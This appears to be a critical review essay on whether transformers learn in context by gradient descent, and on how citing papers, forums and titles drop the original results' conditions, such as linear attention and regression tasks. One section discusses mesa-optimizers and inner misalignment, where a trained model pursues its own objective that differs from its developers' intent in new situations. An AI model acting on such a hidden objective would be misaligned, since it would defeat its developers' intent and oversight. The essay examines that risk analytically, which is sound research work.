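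The tests used Gemma 3, a family of Google language models, and Falcon-7B. For each new token, the procedure ran the original model with the full prompt and recorded every layer's output. It then went through the layers again without the prompt and chose weight changes that reproduced those outputs. With 32-bit numbers, the changed Gemma model picked the same token as the original every time. With a common 16-bit format, agreement fell to 87.5 percent because the formula divides by numbers close to zero. A more stable formula restored it to 100 percent.

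The changed model also matches the original when the original fails. Another prompt asked for exactly 20 words on the meaning of life without the letter e. The original model didn't follow the constraint, and the changed model reproduced its output distribution almost exactly. This is expected because the procedure calculates the new weights from the original model's processing of the prompt. In principle, changing only the last layer would be enough, though this caused numerical problems in practice. We therefore can't use the identity to determine in which layer a prompt has its effect.

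### From an exact equation to an explanation

The proof depends on the MLP multiplying its input by a matrix, not on the prompt's content, whether the answer improves, or how the model got its weights. If examples with wrong labels moved the first query's attention output from 1 to 0.5, the equivalent weight change would be −1, and the equation would still hold exactly. It would also hold exactly for a prompt of random characters or a model with random weights.

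For vectors with one entry, the theorem is the arithmetic identity $a + \delta = a\,(1 + \delta/a)$. Adding 3 to 5 gives the same result as multiplying 5 by 1.6, and adding 3 to 10 gives the same result as multiplying 10 by 1.3. The factor depends on the starting number, so a machine that adds 3 to every number hasn't learned a multiplication factor.

Explaining in-context learning requires explaining why good examples lead to better answers, which in this setting means why they produce a useful $\delta$. The attention layer computes $\delta$, and the theorem takes it as given. Dherin and colleagues nearly make this point when they write that some contextual layers "may be better at providing useful weight modifications than others".

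"Learning without training" also suggests that in-context learning is "less about the internals of self-attention" than about the ability of neural networks to turn a change of input into a change of weights. The paper's reason is that the theorem still holds when a recurrent network replaces attention. But since the theorem holds whatever the layer computes, it can't show that the layer's computation doesn't matter. It applies equally to Mamba and softmax transformers, yet Jelassi and colleagues found that they differ greatly in how well they look up entries in a phone book.

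The follow-up, *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates*, concludes that modern architectures "implicitly fine-tune themselves on their context". The proof supports only the more careful statement in the paper's limitations section, which says the equivalence doesn't imply that "the transformer explicitly executes this exact learning algorithm".

### What the authors think it is good for

Some model-editing methods change facts stored in a language model by making rank-one changes to its MLP weights. Others steer a model by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations. The identity produces both forms, a rank-one matrix and an added bias, and Dherin and colleagues suggest that these methods act on the same mechanism that a model uses to adapt to its prompt.

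The resemblance to fact editing is weaker evidence than it looks. The weight change is rank-one because the formula only has to match the output for one vector, and a rank-one matrix is the simplest change that can do that. A fact edit, however, is meant to keep working in sentences the model hasn't seen yet.

"Learning without training" also proposes tracking the weight changes as a model writes, in case they give early warning of hallucinations, and using them to compare architectures. Neither use requires the model to be running a learning algorithm. The weight changes could be a convenient measure of a prompt's influence, although they contain no information beyond $W$ and the attention outputs used to calculate them.

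Their last suggestion is to combine the changes for many queries, perhaps by averaging, into one fixed change that approximates the prompt for any input. In the one-number example, the average change is 0.6, which gives 2.6 instead of 3 for the first query and 5.2 instead of 4.4 for the second. According to *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates*, Mazzawi and colleagues have since built reusable "thought patches" of this kind, which absorb complex prompts over many generated tokens. A fixed change could fail on a new question. If it succeeds, it has captured something general about the task, which the identity alone does not show. How much it captures will depend on the prompt and the model.

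## How later papers and readers restate the claims

A paper that cites one of these results usually summarizes it in a sentence or two, so it must omit some of the conditions. Omitting the learning rate does little harm, but if the summary doesn't mention that the layer has no softmax, a claim about one special kind of layer becomes a claim about nearly every language model.

### Fifteen citing sentences

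The fifteen sentences in the table below come from papers already known to cite the work and from six full-text preprint searches, four of which covered only 2025 and later. They are not a representative sample, so the counts apply only to them. The searches found no restatement of Katharopoulos and colleagues' claim that transformers are RNNs.

The sentences come from eight papers. Those by Fu and colleagues, Dherin and colleagues, and Xie and colleagues are about in-context learning, as is *Context Collapse*. The other four use the claims for other purposes. *Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?* (Zhang, Choshen and Andreas, 2025) trains a language model so that a gradient step on a text has the same effect as putting the text in the prompt. *Convergence dynamics of Agent-to-Agent Interactions with Misaligned objectives* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and Earle, 2025) analyzes two AI agents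 that take turns working on a problem. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (Xu, Dai and Zhang, 2026) argues that an agent that stores notes hasn't learned in the way a model with changed weights has. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (Yao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reviews statistical and machine learning methods that adjust to context.

| Citing paper | Work cited | Claim as restated | Scope given |
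|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | von Oswald | The analysis covers simple regression tasks and one attention head without softmax | Linear attention, one head, regression |
| Dherin and colleagues | von Oswald | Linear transformers trained on in-context tasks learn updates analogous to gradient descent | Linear attention, in-context training |
| Dherin and colleagues | Dai | The formal analysis is for linear attention, but the experiments use large GPT models | Linear attention for the algebra, language models for the tests |
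| Xu and colleagues | Dai, Akyürek | Under linear self-attention, in-context learning implements gradient descent | Linear attention |
| Fu and colleagues | von Oswald, Dai, others | For linear regression, the dominant hypothesis is that transformers run gradient-based optimization internally | Regression |
| Cosentino and colleagues | von Oswald, Dai, others | Sufficiently trained transformers can implement gradient descent for linear regression | Regression |
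| *Context Collapse* | von Oswald | Transformers trained on regression tasks approximate gradient descent | Regression |
| Yao and colleagues | von Oswald | Training on regression tasks leads transformers to perform gradient descent, and in effect kernel regression | Regression |
| Fu and colleagues | von Oswald | Transformers learn in context via gradient descent, with one update per layer | None |
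| Zhang, Choshen and Andreas | von Oswald, Dai, Ahn | Transformers learn in context by mechanisms similar to gradient descent | None |
| Dherin and colleagues | von Oswald, Dai, others | A prominent hypothesis is that in-context learning is implicit gradient descent, which in effect finetunes the model | None |
| Yao and colleagues | Dai | Transformers can implement compositional families of functions | None |
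| Fu and colleagues | Tarzanagh | Analysis of how transformers do in-context classification | None |
| Fu and colleagues | Dai | Language models with examples in the prompt behave like finetuned models | Language models |
| Yao and colleagues | Dai, Tarzanagh | Pretrained models may run a learned optimization process on the examples | Language models |

Nine of the sentences cite von Oswald and colleagues. Six of the nine mention regression or training on in-context tasks, but only two mention linear attention. Omitting linear attention is more serious, because neither von Oswald's single softmax head nor the deep softmax transformers of Fu and colleagues matched plain gradient descent. The claim that transformers trained on regression perform gradient descent is therefore doubtful for many of the transformers it covers.

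A restatement that omits the conditions isn't necessarily careless. Fu's whole paper is about regression, so a reader who reaches its related-work section already knows the setting. Zhang, Choshen and Andreas write only that earlier work has "suggested" mechanisms "similar to" gradient descent. These words qualify how certain the finding is and how close the resemblance is, but not which models the finding covers. Since the surrounding paragraph is about prompting language models, most readers would probably assume the finding covers those models.

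In a paper about language-model agents, Xu and colleagues need only three words to keep the condition, "under linear self-attention". It fits Dai's algebra but not Akyürek's construction, which the same sentence cites and which also uses feed-forward networks. Xu and colleagues don't use the condition to answer the objection that in-context learning might already amount to learning in the weights. They could have replied that most language models don't use linear attention, but they reply instead that any implicit update disappears once the examples leave the prompt. That answer is better because it would hold even if the gradient-descent claim were true of every transformer.

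Xie and colleagues give the fullest account of von Oswald's restrictions, but they make mistakes about other papers. In their introduction, they cite Garg and colleagues for gradient descent in linear attention, although Garg's models used softmax. They credit Mahankali and colleagues with proving that a single attention layer converges to the global minimum. Mahankali's group proved that every global minimum implements one step of gradient descent, while Zhang, Frei and Bartlett proved convergence. Xie's group also says that Ahn and colleagues' work has no experimental validation, but Ahn's group trained three-layer models and compared them with the theory.

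### One citation for several papers

Some conditions disappear because one sentence cites several papers. Zhang, Choshen and Andreas cite von Oswald, Ahn and Dai together. The first two papers are mostly about linear attention and regression, and the third tests GPT models on text, so a sentence about all three has to leave the conditions out or attach them to a paper they don't fit. Cosentino and colleagues keep the regression condition, and so they cite Dai and colleagues for gradient descent on linear regression, although Dai's experiments were on text classification.

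Grouping papers can also merge two different claims. Dherin and colleagues describe the hypothesis as one in which the forward pass essentially finetunes the model. This fits Dai's account but not von Oswald's theorem, in which the forward pass updates only a small internal linear model. Dherin and colleagues clearly separate the two papers a few sentences later.

The broad sentence in Zhang, Choshen and Andreas's paper is also hard to reconcile with their own results, if it means that prompting works like finetuning. They gave a one-billion-parameter Llama model a passage of text and asked questions about it. With the passage in the prompt, the model answered 87.7 percent correctly. After one gradient step on the passage, with the passage removed from the prompt, it answered 47.3 percent correctly. They then trained the model to answer correctly after one gradient step on a passage, which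 raised the score to 58.6 percent. Training it to match the prompted model's answers instead gave very similar results. If a prompt already had the same effect as a gradient step on the model's weights, the first two scores should have been about the same. The results don't conflict with von Oswald's narrower idea, because a gradient step on an internal linear model could have very different effects from a step on the language model.

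Later papers can also drop the qualifications from critics' claims. Fu and colleagues cite Shen and colleagues as arguing that real language models do not perform in-context learning by gradient descent. In the published version of their paper, Shen and colleagues conclude only that the equivalence remains an open hypothesis.

Later papers in this small set restate the support vector machine result less accurately. Fu and colleagues cite two 2023 papers by Tarzanagh's group for how transformers do in-context classification, but the group's support vector machine papers from that year study the direction that attention weights take during ordinary training. Yao and colleagues cite the group, together with Dai, for the idea that pretrained models run a learned optimization process on the examples in a prompt. The optimization that Tarzanagh and colleagues study is the one that trains the model.

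### Yao and colleagues' review

The July 2026 review by Yao and colleagues is the least accurate of the eight papers on these results. It covers von Oswald, Dai and Garg in a section connecting in-context learning with kernel methods, and describes each paper in terms of that connection.

The connection to von Oswald's work is partly right, since one gradient step from zero is a form of kernel smoothing. But the review's main theorem is about kernel ridge regression, which requires a matrix inverse that a single linear attention layer can't compute. Yao and colleagues also write that Garg's transformers can approximate a wide family of kernel smoothers. Garg's group used a kernel-like formula only as a baseline, and their main linear-regression model came much closer to least squares.

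The review then concludes that all these methods have a common form, in which the prediction is a weighted sum of the labels:

$$\hat{f} = \sum_i \alpha_i\, y_i$$

This is correct, but very different methods share the form. For the earlier examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) and a query of 3, three of them give:

| Method | Weight on the label 2 | Weight on the label 4 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step, learning rate 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 1.5 |
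| Softmax average | 0.05 | 0.95 | 3.9 |
| Least squares | 0.60 | 1.20 | 6 |

Knowing that a transformer's prediction has this form doesn't reveal which method it uses. Yao and colleagues also widen the scope of their argument, starting with transformers trained on simple regression tasks but later writing, when they state the common form, that the weights emerge from a transformer's attention patterns "after pretraining". They offer no separate evidence about pretrained models at that point.

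The review wrongly presents Dai and colleagues' paper as an argument that attention layers can implement compositional families of functions. Dai and colleagues argue that examples in a prompt act like a finetuning update. The review also describes the weight changes in Dherin and colleagues' theorem as a concrete mechanistic account of how context-dependent behavior arises, but the theorem takes the attention layer's response to the prompt as given.

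Yao and colleagues are much more careful with their own theorem, and list its conditions in the abstract: squared loss, linear prediction heads and fixed features. Cosentino and colleagues also state their restrictions in their abstract, as do Kaneko and Baldwin.

### From a linear layer to conversations between agents

Cosentino and colleagues use the restated claim as a premise. They rely mainly on a 2025 paper by Huang and colleagues about a simplified form of chain-of-thought prompting, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps. They describe the paper's model as a single layer of linear attention with a regression problem in its prompt. In their description, the model outputs an estimate of the regression weights, takes it back as input, and improves it by one gradient step each time.

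Von Oswald's group scored only the prediction for the query, and the gradient step emerged from training. Huang's model instead learned from the gradient-descent estimates themselves, so it was taught to take gradient steps. This result is good evidence that a linear layer can learn the procedure, but no evidence that a model would adopt it without being shown.

Cosentino and colleagues introduce these results as part of an emerging view of language-model inference as "in-context optimization", and they use the linear layer as a proxy for language-model agents. Two agents, W and U, take turns improving a shared estimate. Agent W takes U's latest estimate $u_t$ and moves it toward its own target $w^*$:

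$$w_{t+1} = u_t - \eta\, S_W\,(u_t - w^*)$$

The matrix $S_W$ measures how much the inputs in W's prompt vary in each direction. Agent U then does the same with its own target and matrix. Suppose there is only one input variable, W's target is 2 and U's is 4. If their inputs vary equally and the steps are small, the estimate settles near 3 and neither agent reaches its target. If W's inputs have three times the variance of U's, it settles near 2.5. The paper extends this analysis to prompts that let one agent reach its target while preventing the other from reaching its own.

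The mathematics follows if both agents take gradient steps. Cosentino and colleagues say in the abstract that this is a simplified setting, and they tested GPT-5-mini only on linear regression tasks. But they also use this mathematical model to interpret failures in real multi-agent systems, comparing vague role descriptions to misaligned regression targets. This is only an analogy unless a language model in an ordinary conversation moves toward some target by something like gradient steps, which neither von Oswald's experiments nor Dai's tested.

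They argue that the linearity comes from the regression objective, not the architecture, so a full transformer trained for such optimization would behave the same way. This is right if the training teaches the transformer to take gradient steps. It doesn't follow for a transformer that has only learned to solve regression problems, because the ones Fu and colleagues trained behaved more like Newton's method.

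### How often citations distort their sources

Scholars in other fields have measured how common such changes are. *The Noisy Path from Source to Citation* (Chen, Teplitskiy and Jurgens, 2025) reports that Cobb and colleagues (2024) checked 3,347 citing claims in leading psychology journals and found that about 19 percent left out crucial nuances or misrepresented the source. It also describes Greenberg's (2009) finding in biomedical research that a hypothesis can come to look like an accepted fact when papers keep citing one another in support of it without direct evidence.

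In the best-known case, later papers left out a condition of the original claim. In 1980, Porter and Jick published a short letter reporting that addiction was rare among hospital patients treated with opioids. By 2017, other publications had cited it more than 600 times, often as evidence that opioid prescriptions were safe in general. Fewer than 20 percent of those publications mentioned that the patients had been in hospital. Chen and colleagues cite research that links this pattern to the opioid epidemic.

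Chen and colleagues tried to measure the accuracy of citations automatically. From about 42 million papers in English, they picked out sentences that report a finding and end with a citation to a single source. They used a language model to compare each sentence with the results and conclusions in the cited paper and score the match from 1 (completely different claims) to 5 (identical claims). Keeping the highest score for each citing sentence gave them about 13 million pairs of sentences, with most scores in a random sample around 3.5. Scores were higher when authors cited recent work, open-access work, work in their own field or their own earlier papers.

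They also looked for a "telephone effect", in which authors pick up a distorted version of a claim from an intermediate paper. They found about 50,000 pairs of papers, matched by field and publication year, that cited the same claim from the same original. In each pair, one paper also cited an intermediate paper that had cited the original. These papers scored 0.06 lower, and their scores were correlated with how accurately the intermediate paper had cited the original.

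A difference of 0.06 is only 1.5 percent of the distance between the lowest and highest scores, and it might have other causes. A paper that cites both the original and an intermediary may cover more literature and give less attention to each source. The correlation could arise because some claims are harder to paraphrase than others, which would lower both papers' scores without either author copying the other.

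The table includes two groups of three papers with this structure, and in both the effect seems to go the other way. Xie and colleagues cite both von Oswald and Fu, and they include the conditions on von Oswald's result even though Fu restates it in one sentence without any. Yao and colleagues cite von Oswald and Dherin but don't specify linear transformers, although Dherin does. Two cases are too few to count against an average over 50,000 pairs. They also don't show that anyone learned about von Oswald's result from the intermediate paper, since people can cite a paper without reading it closely.

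These studies are difficult to apply to machine learning theory. Cobb's figure is for psychology, and Greenberg's work is on biomedicine. Chen and colleagues cover many fields but don't measure whether papers that cite a theorem keep its assumptions. Their selection rule would also exclude most of the fifteen sentences in the table, because those sentences cite several papers at once or name the authors at the start. Only two, both from Yao and colleagues' review, end with a citation to a single source.

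Another problem is that the original paper may itself contain the broad version of the claim. In von Oswald's abstract, the restriction to regression comes in a separate sentence from the main claim. Because the method compares single sentences and keeps the best match, a citing sentence that repeats only the main claim could get a very high score even though it omits the restriction.

### Readers on AI safety forums

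One poster on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, first took von Oswald's abstract to be an explanation of how GPT learns from examples. The inference is easy to follow, because the abstract is about understanding optimized transformers that learn in context, and GPT is a trained transformer that learns in context. The poster had skipped over the phrase about auto-regressive tasks, expecting the rest of the paper to explain it, and had told a discussion group that the paper was very exciting.

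The reader changed their mind after reading more closely and seeing that the models were small and had learned only regression, and that the strongest results needed linear attention. The reader still thought it was a good study of those models. The mistake can't have come from a lack of expertise, because the reader had tried linear attention, including the version by Katharopoulos and colleagues, in a self-driving car's perception system. It hadn't worked even on toy problems, which made the reader suspicious of results that depend on linearity. The case fits the finding by Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues that people interpret generic conclusions broadly, though one post is only an anecdote.

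In another forum exchange, one participant wrote that transformers seem to take a step of gradient descent on an abstract version of the problem they are given. A second asked for a reference and found it hard to believe that this held beyond toy models. They guessed, correctly, that the claim came from von Oswald's paper, and listed how its setup differs from models such as Llama and GPT-4. The first participant replied that there was plenty of related work, much of which they admitted they had not read, and quoted an earlier comment in which the second had accepted that such papers provide good behavioral evidence for something close to gradient descent.

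The first participant listed eight more papers, but several don't address the objection. Mahankali's theorem is about one layer of linear attention, Garg's group trained models on synthetic functions, and Fu's paper argues against plain gradient descent. Another explains in-context learning as Bayesian inference, which is usually seen as a rival account. Dai's paper is more relevant because it tests pretrained language models, though its evidence is weak for other reasons. A long list of papers can look like independent confirmation even when most of them share the restriction the reader is worried about.

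Surveys for safety readers can have the same problem. *A Review of In-Context Learning Hypotheses for Automated AI Alignment Research*, a forum post, defines in-context learning as a behavior of pretrained large language models. Under that definition, any result about in-context learning sounds like a result about language models. The post notes that Akyürek and colleagues studied only linear regression, but in the same paragraph credits them with showing that "LLMs" switch between algorithms depending on their size, although the result was for models trained on regression. It also reports von Oswald's claim to a mechanistic understanding of trained transformers but omits the restriction to regression problems. The post uses cautious verbs such as "claim" and "suggest", and it covers both Deutch's objections and the Bayesian account.

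### Why "mesa-optimizer" raised the stakes

Safety researchers cared whether transformers run gradient descent because a transformer that does could be a mesa-optimizer, a trained model that is itself an optimizer with its own objective. Training selects a model for how well it does on the training objective, but the model's own objective could be different. The two might favor the same behavior during training and different behavior in a new situation. Researchers call this mismatch inner misalignment. The Alignment Forum reader was initially excited partly about finally having a real mesa-optimizer to study.

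*A Review of In-Context Learning Hypotheses for Automated AI Alignment Research* argues that the risk is lower if in-context learning is implicit Bayesian inference, because the model is then only locating concepts it learned in pretraining. If the model is instead simulating gradient descent, the post argues, it has learned a learning process, which might optimize for unexpected goals and would be harder to align. The post also credits von Oswald's group with suggesting that language models learn in context through mesa-optimization. The experiments in the group's later paper on mesa-optimization used synthetic sequences, so they support this at most as a conjecture about language models.

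The two kinds of risk are also less distinct than they seem. The post accepts that gradient descent can itself be interpreted as Bayesian inference. If both names can describe the same computation, the danger depends on what the model is optimizing, how flexibly it does so and whether the objective carries over from one prompt to the next, not on which name we choose.

In von Oswald's construction, the internal objective is the squared error on the examples in the prompt, and every new prompt begins from the same starting weight. This objective can still differ from what a developer wants. If someone changes the labels in the earlier examples from 2 and 4 to −2 and −4, the layer's prediction for a query of 3 changes from 1.5 to −1.5, because the layer fits whatever labels it receives. The bad prompt causes a wrong prediction, but the model has no goal that it could pursue in the next prompt.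 The layer's single gradient descent step is also a weighted sum of labels, and readers probably wouldn't have worried about it if it had been described that way.

The concern about larger models may still be valid, since a language model might have learned an internal objective much richer than squared error, and its training might not reveal it. To find out, researchers would have to identify such an objective and test whether it persists across prompts and conflicts with what the developers intended. The regression experiments make the idea easier to study but provide very little evidence about how likely it is.

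## The case for simplified models and short titles

Researchers can prove very little about a full transformer trained on text. If they remove the softmax and the feed-forward networks and replace the text with regression problems, they can sometimes calculate the best possible weights exactly, then change one condition at a time to see what depends on it. The resulting theorems are narrow, but researchers could not prove them without these simplifications. A correct prediction about full transformers counts in favor of a simplified model if the prediction could have turned out false. Two papers on linear attention offer evidence of roughly this kind.

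### Why transformers are hard to train

Ahn, Yun and colleagues (2023), in *Linear attention is (maybe) all you need (to understand transformer optimization)*, used linear attention to model how transformers train rather than what a trained network computes. They trained three layers of linear attention on regression with five input variables and looked for five features that other researchers had reported in larger networks. Most involve comparing Adam, which adapts its step sizes, with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which doesn't.

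| Feature | Meaning | Networks used for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Adam beats SGD | The training loss falls faster with Adam | Transformers on three language datasets |
| Heavy-tailed noise | A gradient estimated from a small batch is occasionally very far from the true one | The same transformers |
| Robust condition number | The largest curvature of the loss, divided by the median curvature, is lower with Adam | A transformer that classifies film reviews |
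| Directional smoothness | The loss curves less along Adam's steps | Transformers, in work by Pan and Li |
| Generalized smoothness | The curvature grows with the gradient | An LSTM, which is not a transformer |

All five features appeared in the linear model, though to different extents. Ahn and colleagues show this mostly by placing their plots beside plots from earlier papers, so the match is in general shape.

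The condition number is the main exception, because there Ahn and colleagues compare figures. They divide SGD's value by Adam's, so a ratio above 1 means that Adam found the more even landscape. The ratios ranged from 1.58 to 9.57 for their linear models and from 1.43 to 3.54 for the full transformer. The transformer ratios come from *How Does Adaptive Optimization Impact Local Neural Network Geometry?* (Jiang, Malik and Li, 2022), but Ahn and colleagues show only three of the seven layers in that paper's table. At the later of two measurements, the other four had ratios between 0.94 and 1.33, and including them lowers the average from about 1.9 to 1.5. However, Jiang and colleagues also trained a transformer to translate German into English, and its ratios ranged from 1.2 to 8.6 by the end, so the linear models' larger values aren't unusual.

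A simplified model can share a feature with a transformer for a different reason. Suppose we minimize the loss $\tfrac12(100a^2+b^2)$, starting from $a=b=1$. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01 brings $a$ to zero in one step but lowers $b$ by only 1 percent per step, so $b$ is still 0.37 after 100 steps. A learning rate above 0.02 would make $a$ grow without limit. Sign descent, which moves every coordinate by the same fixed amount, brings both to zero in 100 steps of 0.01. Kunstner, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Noise Is Not the Main Factor Behind the Gap* that Adam behaves much like sign descent when the batches are large. An advantage for Adam could therefore appear in a problem with two variables and no network. Finding all five features together is better evidence, but several of them could follow from the same uneven curvature.

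The linear model is more useful for experiments that would be difficult with text. One hypothesis was that Adam does better on language because it copes with heavy-tailed noise. Kunstner and colleagues tested this by using the whole dataset for every step, which removes the sampling noise, and Adam's advantage did not shrink. Ahn and colleagues used the linear model to vary the data instead, comparing inputs of equal length with inputs whose lengths were heavy-tailed but had the same average square. The heavy-tailed inputs made the gradient noise heavy-tailed and slowed both optimizers, but Adam's relative advantage was about the same in both cases. The simplified model and the full transformers therefore both provided evidence against the hypothesis.

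In a section heading, Ahn and colleagues claim that shallow linear transformers have "the same loss landscape" as practical deep ones, which five shared features can't establish. In their conclusion, however, they concede that the findings lack a solid theoretical foundation and that regression may not capture the features of language data.

Their own networks learned only regression, but two of the comparisons they borrowed involve pretrained language models. Kunstner's group fine-tuned DistilBERT on one of its three language datasets, and Jiang's film-review classifier was a fine-tuned BERT-small. Both comparisons concern how the loss behaves during fine-tuning, so they provide no evidence about how a language model uses examples in a prompt.

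### Predicting how much data a transformer needs

Lu, Letey and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, derive numerical predictions and then test them on transformers with softmax and feed-forward networks. They wanted to know how many training sequences a model needs before it can learn new regression tasks from a prompt. Their simplified layer has about $d^2$ adjustable weights, where $d$ is the number of input variables, so the natural measure of the amount of training data is $\tau = n/d^2$, where $n$ is the number of training sequences. With very long prompts, a very large variety of tasks and no penalty on large weights, the predicted error on a new task is

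$$\text{error} = \begin{cases} 1-\tau+\dfrac{\rho}{1-\tau} & \tau<1\\[2mm] \dfrac{\rho\,\tau}{\tau-1} & \tau>1\end{cases}$$

where $\rho$ is the variance of the noise in the labels. If $\rho$ is 0.01, the error falls from 0.52 at $\tau=0.5$ to 0.20 at $\tau=0.9$, rises to 1.01 at $\tau=0.99$ and becomes infinite at $\tau=1$. At $\tau=2$ it is only 0.02. Statisticians call this pattern double descent. The peak comes at the point where the layer has just enough weights to fit every training sequence, noise included. Some of the derivations are heuristic, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge, but simulations of the simplified layer agree with them.

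The theory puts this threshold at $n=d^2$, or 400 sequences for 20 input variables and 6,400 for 80. Lu and colleagues located the threshold in several kinds of trained model and fitted the exponent of $d$:

| Model | Exponent | Effect of doubling $d$ on the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | 2 | 4 times as many sequences |
| Linear attention with all its weights | 1.87 | 3.7 times |
| Softmax attention alone | 1.66 | 3.2 times |
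| Two blocks of softmax attention and MLP | 2.13 | 4.4 times |
| Three blocks of softmax attention and MLP | 2.08 | 4.2 times |

The models most like a real transformer were among the closest to the prediction, which is a good result for a theory with no softmax or MLP. However, the fit leaves the height of each line free, so for the nonlinear models it tests only how fast the threshold grows, not how large it is.

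The exponent also has a simpler explanation. In all of these networks, the attention matrices have about $d$ rows and $d$ columns, and the MLPs have about $d$ hidden units, so the number of weights grows as $d^2$. If a network can fit its training data until the sequences outnumber the weights, the threshold would grow as $d^2$ whether or not linear attention was a good model of the network. An MLP with a fixed number of hidden units would be a more demanding test of that model.

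The second prediction is less open to this objection. Suppose the training sequences use only $k$ different regression tasks. To test whether a model has memorized those tasks or learned to solve new ones, Lu and colleagues subtract its error on the training tasks from its error on new tasks. In the limit of long prompts and abundant data, the predicted gap shrinks in proportion to $1-k/d$, where $d$ is the number of input variables, and disappears when $k$ reaches $d$. A transformer with two softmax blocks showed a similar transition, and its curves for 20, 40 and 80 input variables nearly coincided when plotted against $k/d$. The gap seemed to vanish at a somewhat smaller $k$ than predicted, which Lu and colleagues suggest may be because the larger model needs fewer tasks. Other researchers had already seen full transformers change from memorizing to generalizing, so the theory's contribution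 is the prediction that the number of tasks needed grows in proportion to $d$.

Lu and colleagues say they do not expect the linear layer's specific algorithm to carry over to nonlinear models, and they test only the scaling and the general pattern. This is a sensible use of a simplified model, since Fu and colleagues found that deep softmax transformers progress through regression problems very differently from a single linear layer. Lu and colleagues did not test any pretrained language models, and they warn that double descent is unlikely to appear when every training step uses fresh data, which is close to how developers train large language models.

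### The complaint about wording

A narrow result can be useful even if its title is too broad, so the success of these models doesn't settle how authors should describe them. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) object to several relevant habits, including presenting speculation as explanation. For example, the inventors of batch normalization, a technique for stabilizing training, attributed its success to a reduction in "internal covariate shift" but never specified how to measure that shift. Some later work suggests the explanation is wrong, yet another paper repeated it as well known.

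"Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship" criticizes technical terms with suggestive everyday meanings, such as "thought vectors" or "reading comprehension", because those meanings add claims that nobody has argued for. It also criticizes "mathiness", a word taken from the economist Paul Romer, for writing that mixes theorems and informal claims without making clear how they are related. One of its examples is the paper that introduced Adam, which includes a theorem about convex problems although its main subject is neural networks, whose losses aren't convex. The proof later turned out to be wrong.

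Lipton and Steinhardt's essay predates all five transformer claims, but parts of it apply closely to them. Dai and colleagues call value vectors "meta-gradients", though these vectors need not be gradients of any error on the examples. Dherin and colleagues offer their identity as a possible reason why language models learn in context, and they mark this as speculation with the word "may". Von Oswald and colleagues stated their broad idea separately, as Lipton and Steinhardt recommend, in a numbered hypothesis, but they also used it as the title.

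Lipton and Steinhardt suggest that authors ask whether they would rely on an explanation to make a prediction or to get a system working. For transformers trained on regression, Lu's theory does fairly well on this test. Dherin's identity does badly because it is true no matter what answer the model gives.

Lipton and Steinhardt's evidence is also limited. They chose their examples, including some from their own papers, to illustrate the habits, and they say their claim that the habits are becoming more common is speculation. Some readers of their drafts offered a counterargument, comparing research to stochastic gradient descent, which takes noisier steps than ordinary gradient descent but often reaches a good solution sooner. They also acknowledge that strict standards could delay unusual ideas, and that in economics a paper can take years to publish. They would rather see an idea published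 in a paper that ignores their advice than not published at all.

I find these arguments more convincing for experiments than for titles, because extra experiments can take weeks and a lot of computing, whereas adding "linear" to a title takes no time. The complaint still circulates. *pAI/MSc* (2026), a paper on machine learning theory research, cites a 2019 blog post in which the statistician Andrew Gelman points to the essay and discusses hype and the use of "provably".

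### Titles with and without their scope

Mahankali and colleagues use "provably" in their title, but they have a theorem to justify it, and the full title ends "with One Layer of Linear Self-Attention". Other papers on similar subjects include less:

| Paper | Limits in the title | Main limits left out |
|---|---|---|
| Mahankali and colleagues | One gradient step, one layer, linear attention | Gaussian inputs |
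| Schlag and colleagues | Linear transformers | Normalization |
| Lu and colleagues | Linear attention, a limit of large size | Regression |
| Zhang, Frei and Bartlett | Trained models, linear tasks | One layer, linear attention |
| Katharopoulos and colleagues | Linear attention, in the subtitle only | Few |
| von Oswald and colleagues | None | Linear attention, regression |
| Tarzanagh and colleagues | None | One layer, the limit of long training |

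Schlag's title, *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, states its most important condition, linearity, and is still short and memorable. It has seven words, one more than von Oswald's. A subtitle is a less reliable place for a condition, because anyone who shortens the title at the colon loses it. *Transformers are RNNs* mentions linear attention only in its subtitle, "Fast autoregressive transformers with linear attention", which *Exact Linear Attention* (2026) includes when it lists the paper.

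The broad titles have a reasonable defense. Readers use a title to find and remember a paper, and they can look up the conditions in the abstract. A broad title also gives other researchers something to test. Shen and colleagues' title repeats von Oswald's almost word for word, but adds "pretrained" and is phrased as a question. A title about one linear layer would probably not have led anyone to test the claim on LLaMA. But this defense works best if readers treat the title as a hypothesis, and Peters and colleagues' finding about generic conclusions suggests that many will take it as a broad result.

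### Changes between versions

Some authors have revised their titles. Dai and colleagues changed "Secretly" to "Implicitly", and the new word is on the published paper's title page. The publisher's online record and ready-made citation still have the old one, so both versions remain in use. "Implicitly" is more modest, but the title's scope is the same. Both titles attribute gradient descent to language models, and neither mentions that the algebra requires attention without softmax.

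Fu and colleagues made a larger change. Lu and colleagues cite the Fu paper under its earlier title, *Transformers learn higher-order optimization methods for in-context learning: A study with linear models*. The later title replaces "in-context learning" with "in-context linear regression", which moves the restriction from the subtitle into the main claim. It also says transformers learn to achieve second-order convergence *rates*, where the old title said they learn higher-order *methods*. This second change is at least as important, because the experiments couldn't identify a single method.

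Shen and colleagues removed "really" from the title *Do pretrained Transformers Really Learn In-context by Gradient Descent?* The word suggested that the answer was no, but the paper leaves the hypothesis open. They kept "pretrained", which sets the scope of the question.

Of these revisions, "linear regression" changes what the claim covers, while "implicitly" changes its manner and dropping "really" changes its tone. In Ahn and colleagues' title, "(maybe)" expresses doubt without narrowing the claim, and the second parenthesis limits the claim to optimization.

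### Two shorter claims that are true

"Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent" could become "Linear attention can do regression in context by gradient descent". The revised title is true of both the weights that von Oswald and colleagues set by hand and the single layer they trained. It uses "can" because some training runs, such as those with very few tasks, may reach a different solution. It uses "do" instead of "learn" because readers might take the original title to mean that the layers learned their weights by gradient descent, which every layer in these experiments also did.

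The new version has ten words instead of six and is much less exciting. It leaves out the softmax experiments, the evidence that deeper linear models use GD++, and the conjecture about transformers in general. It is still slightly too broad, because "gradient descent" sounds like a procedure that could minimize any loss, whereas this layer has the squared error built in.

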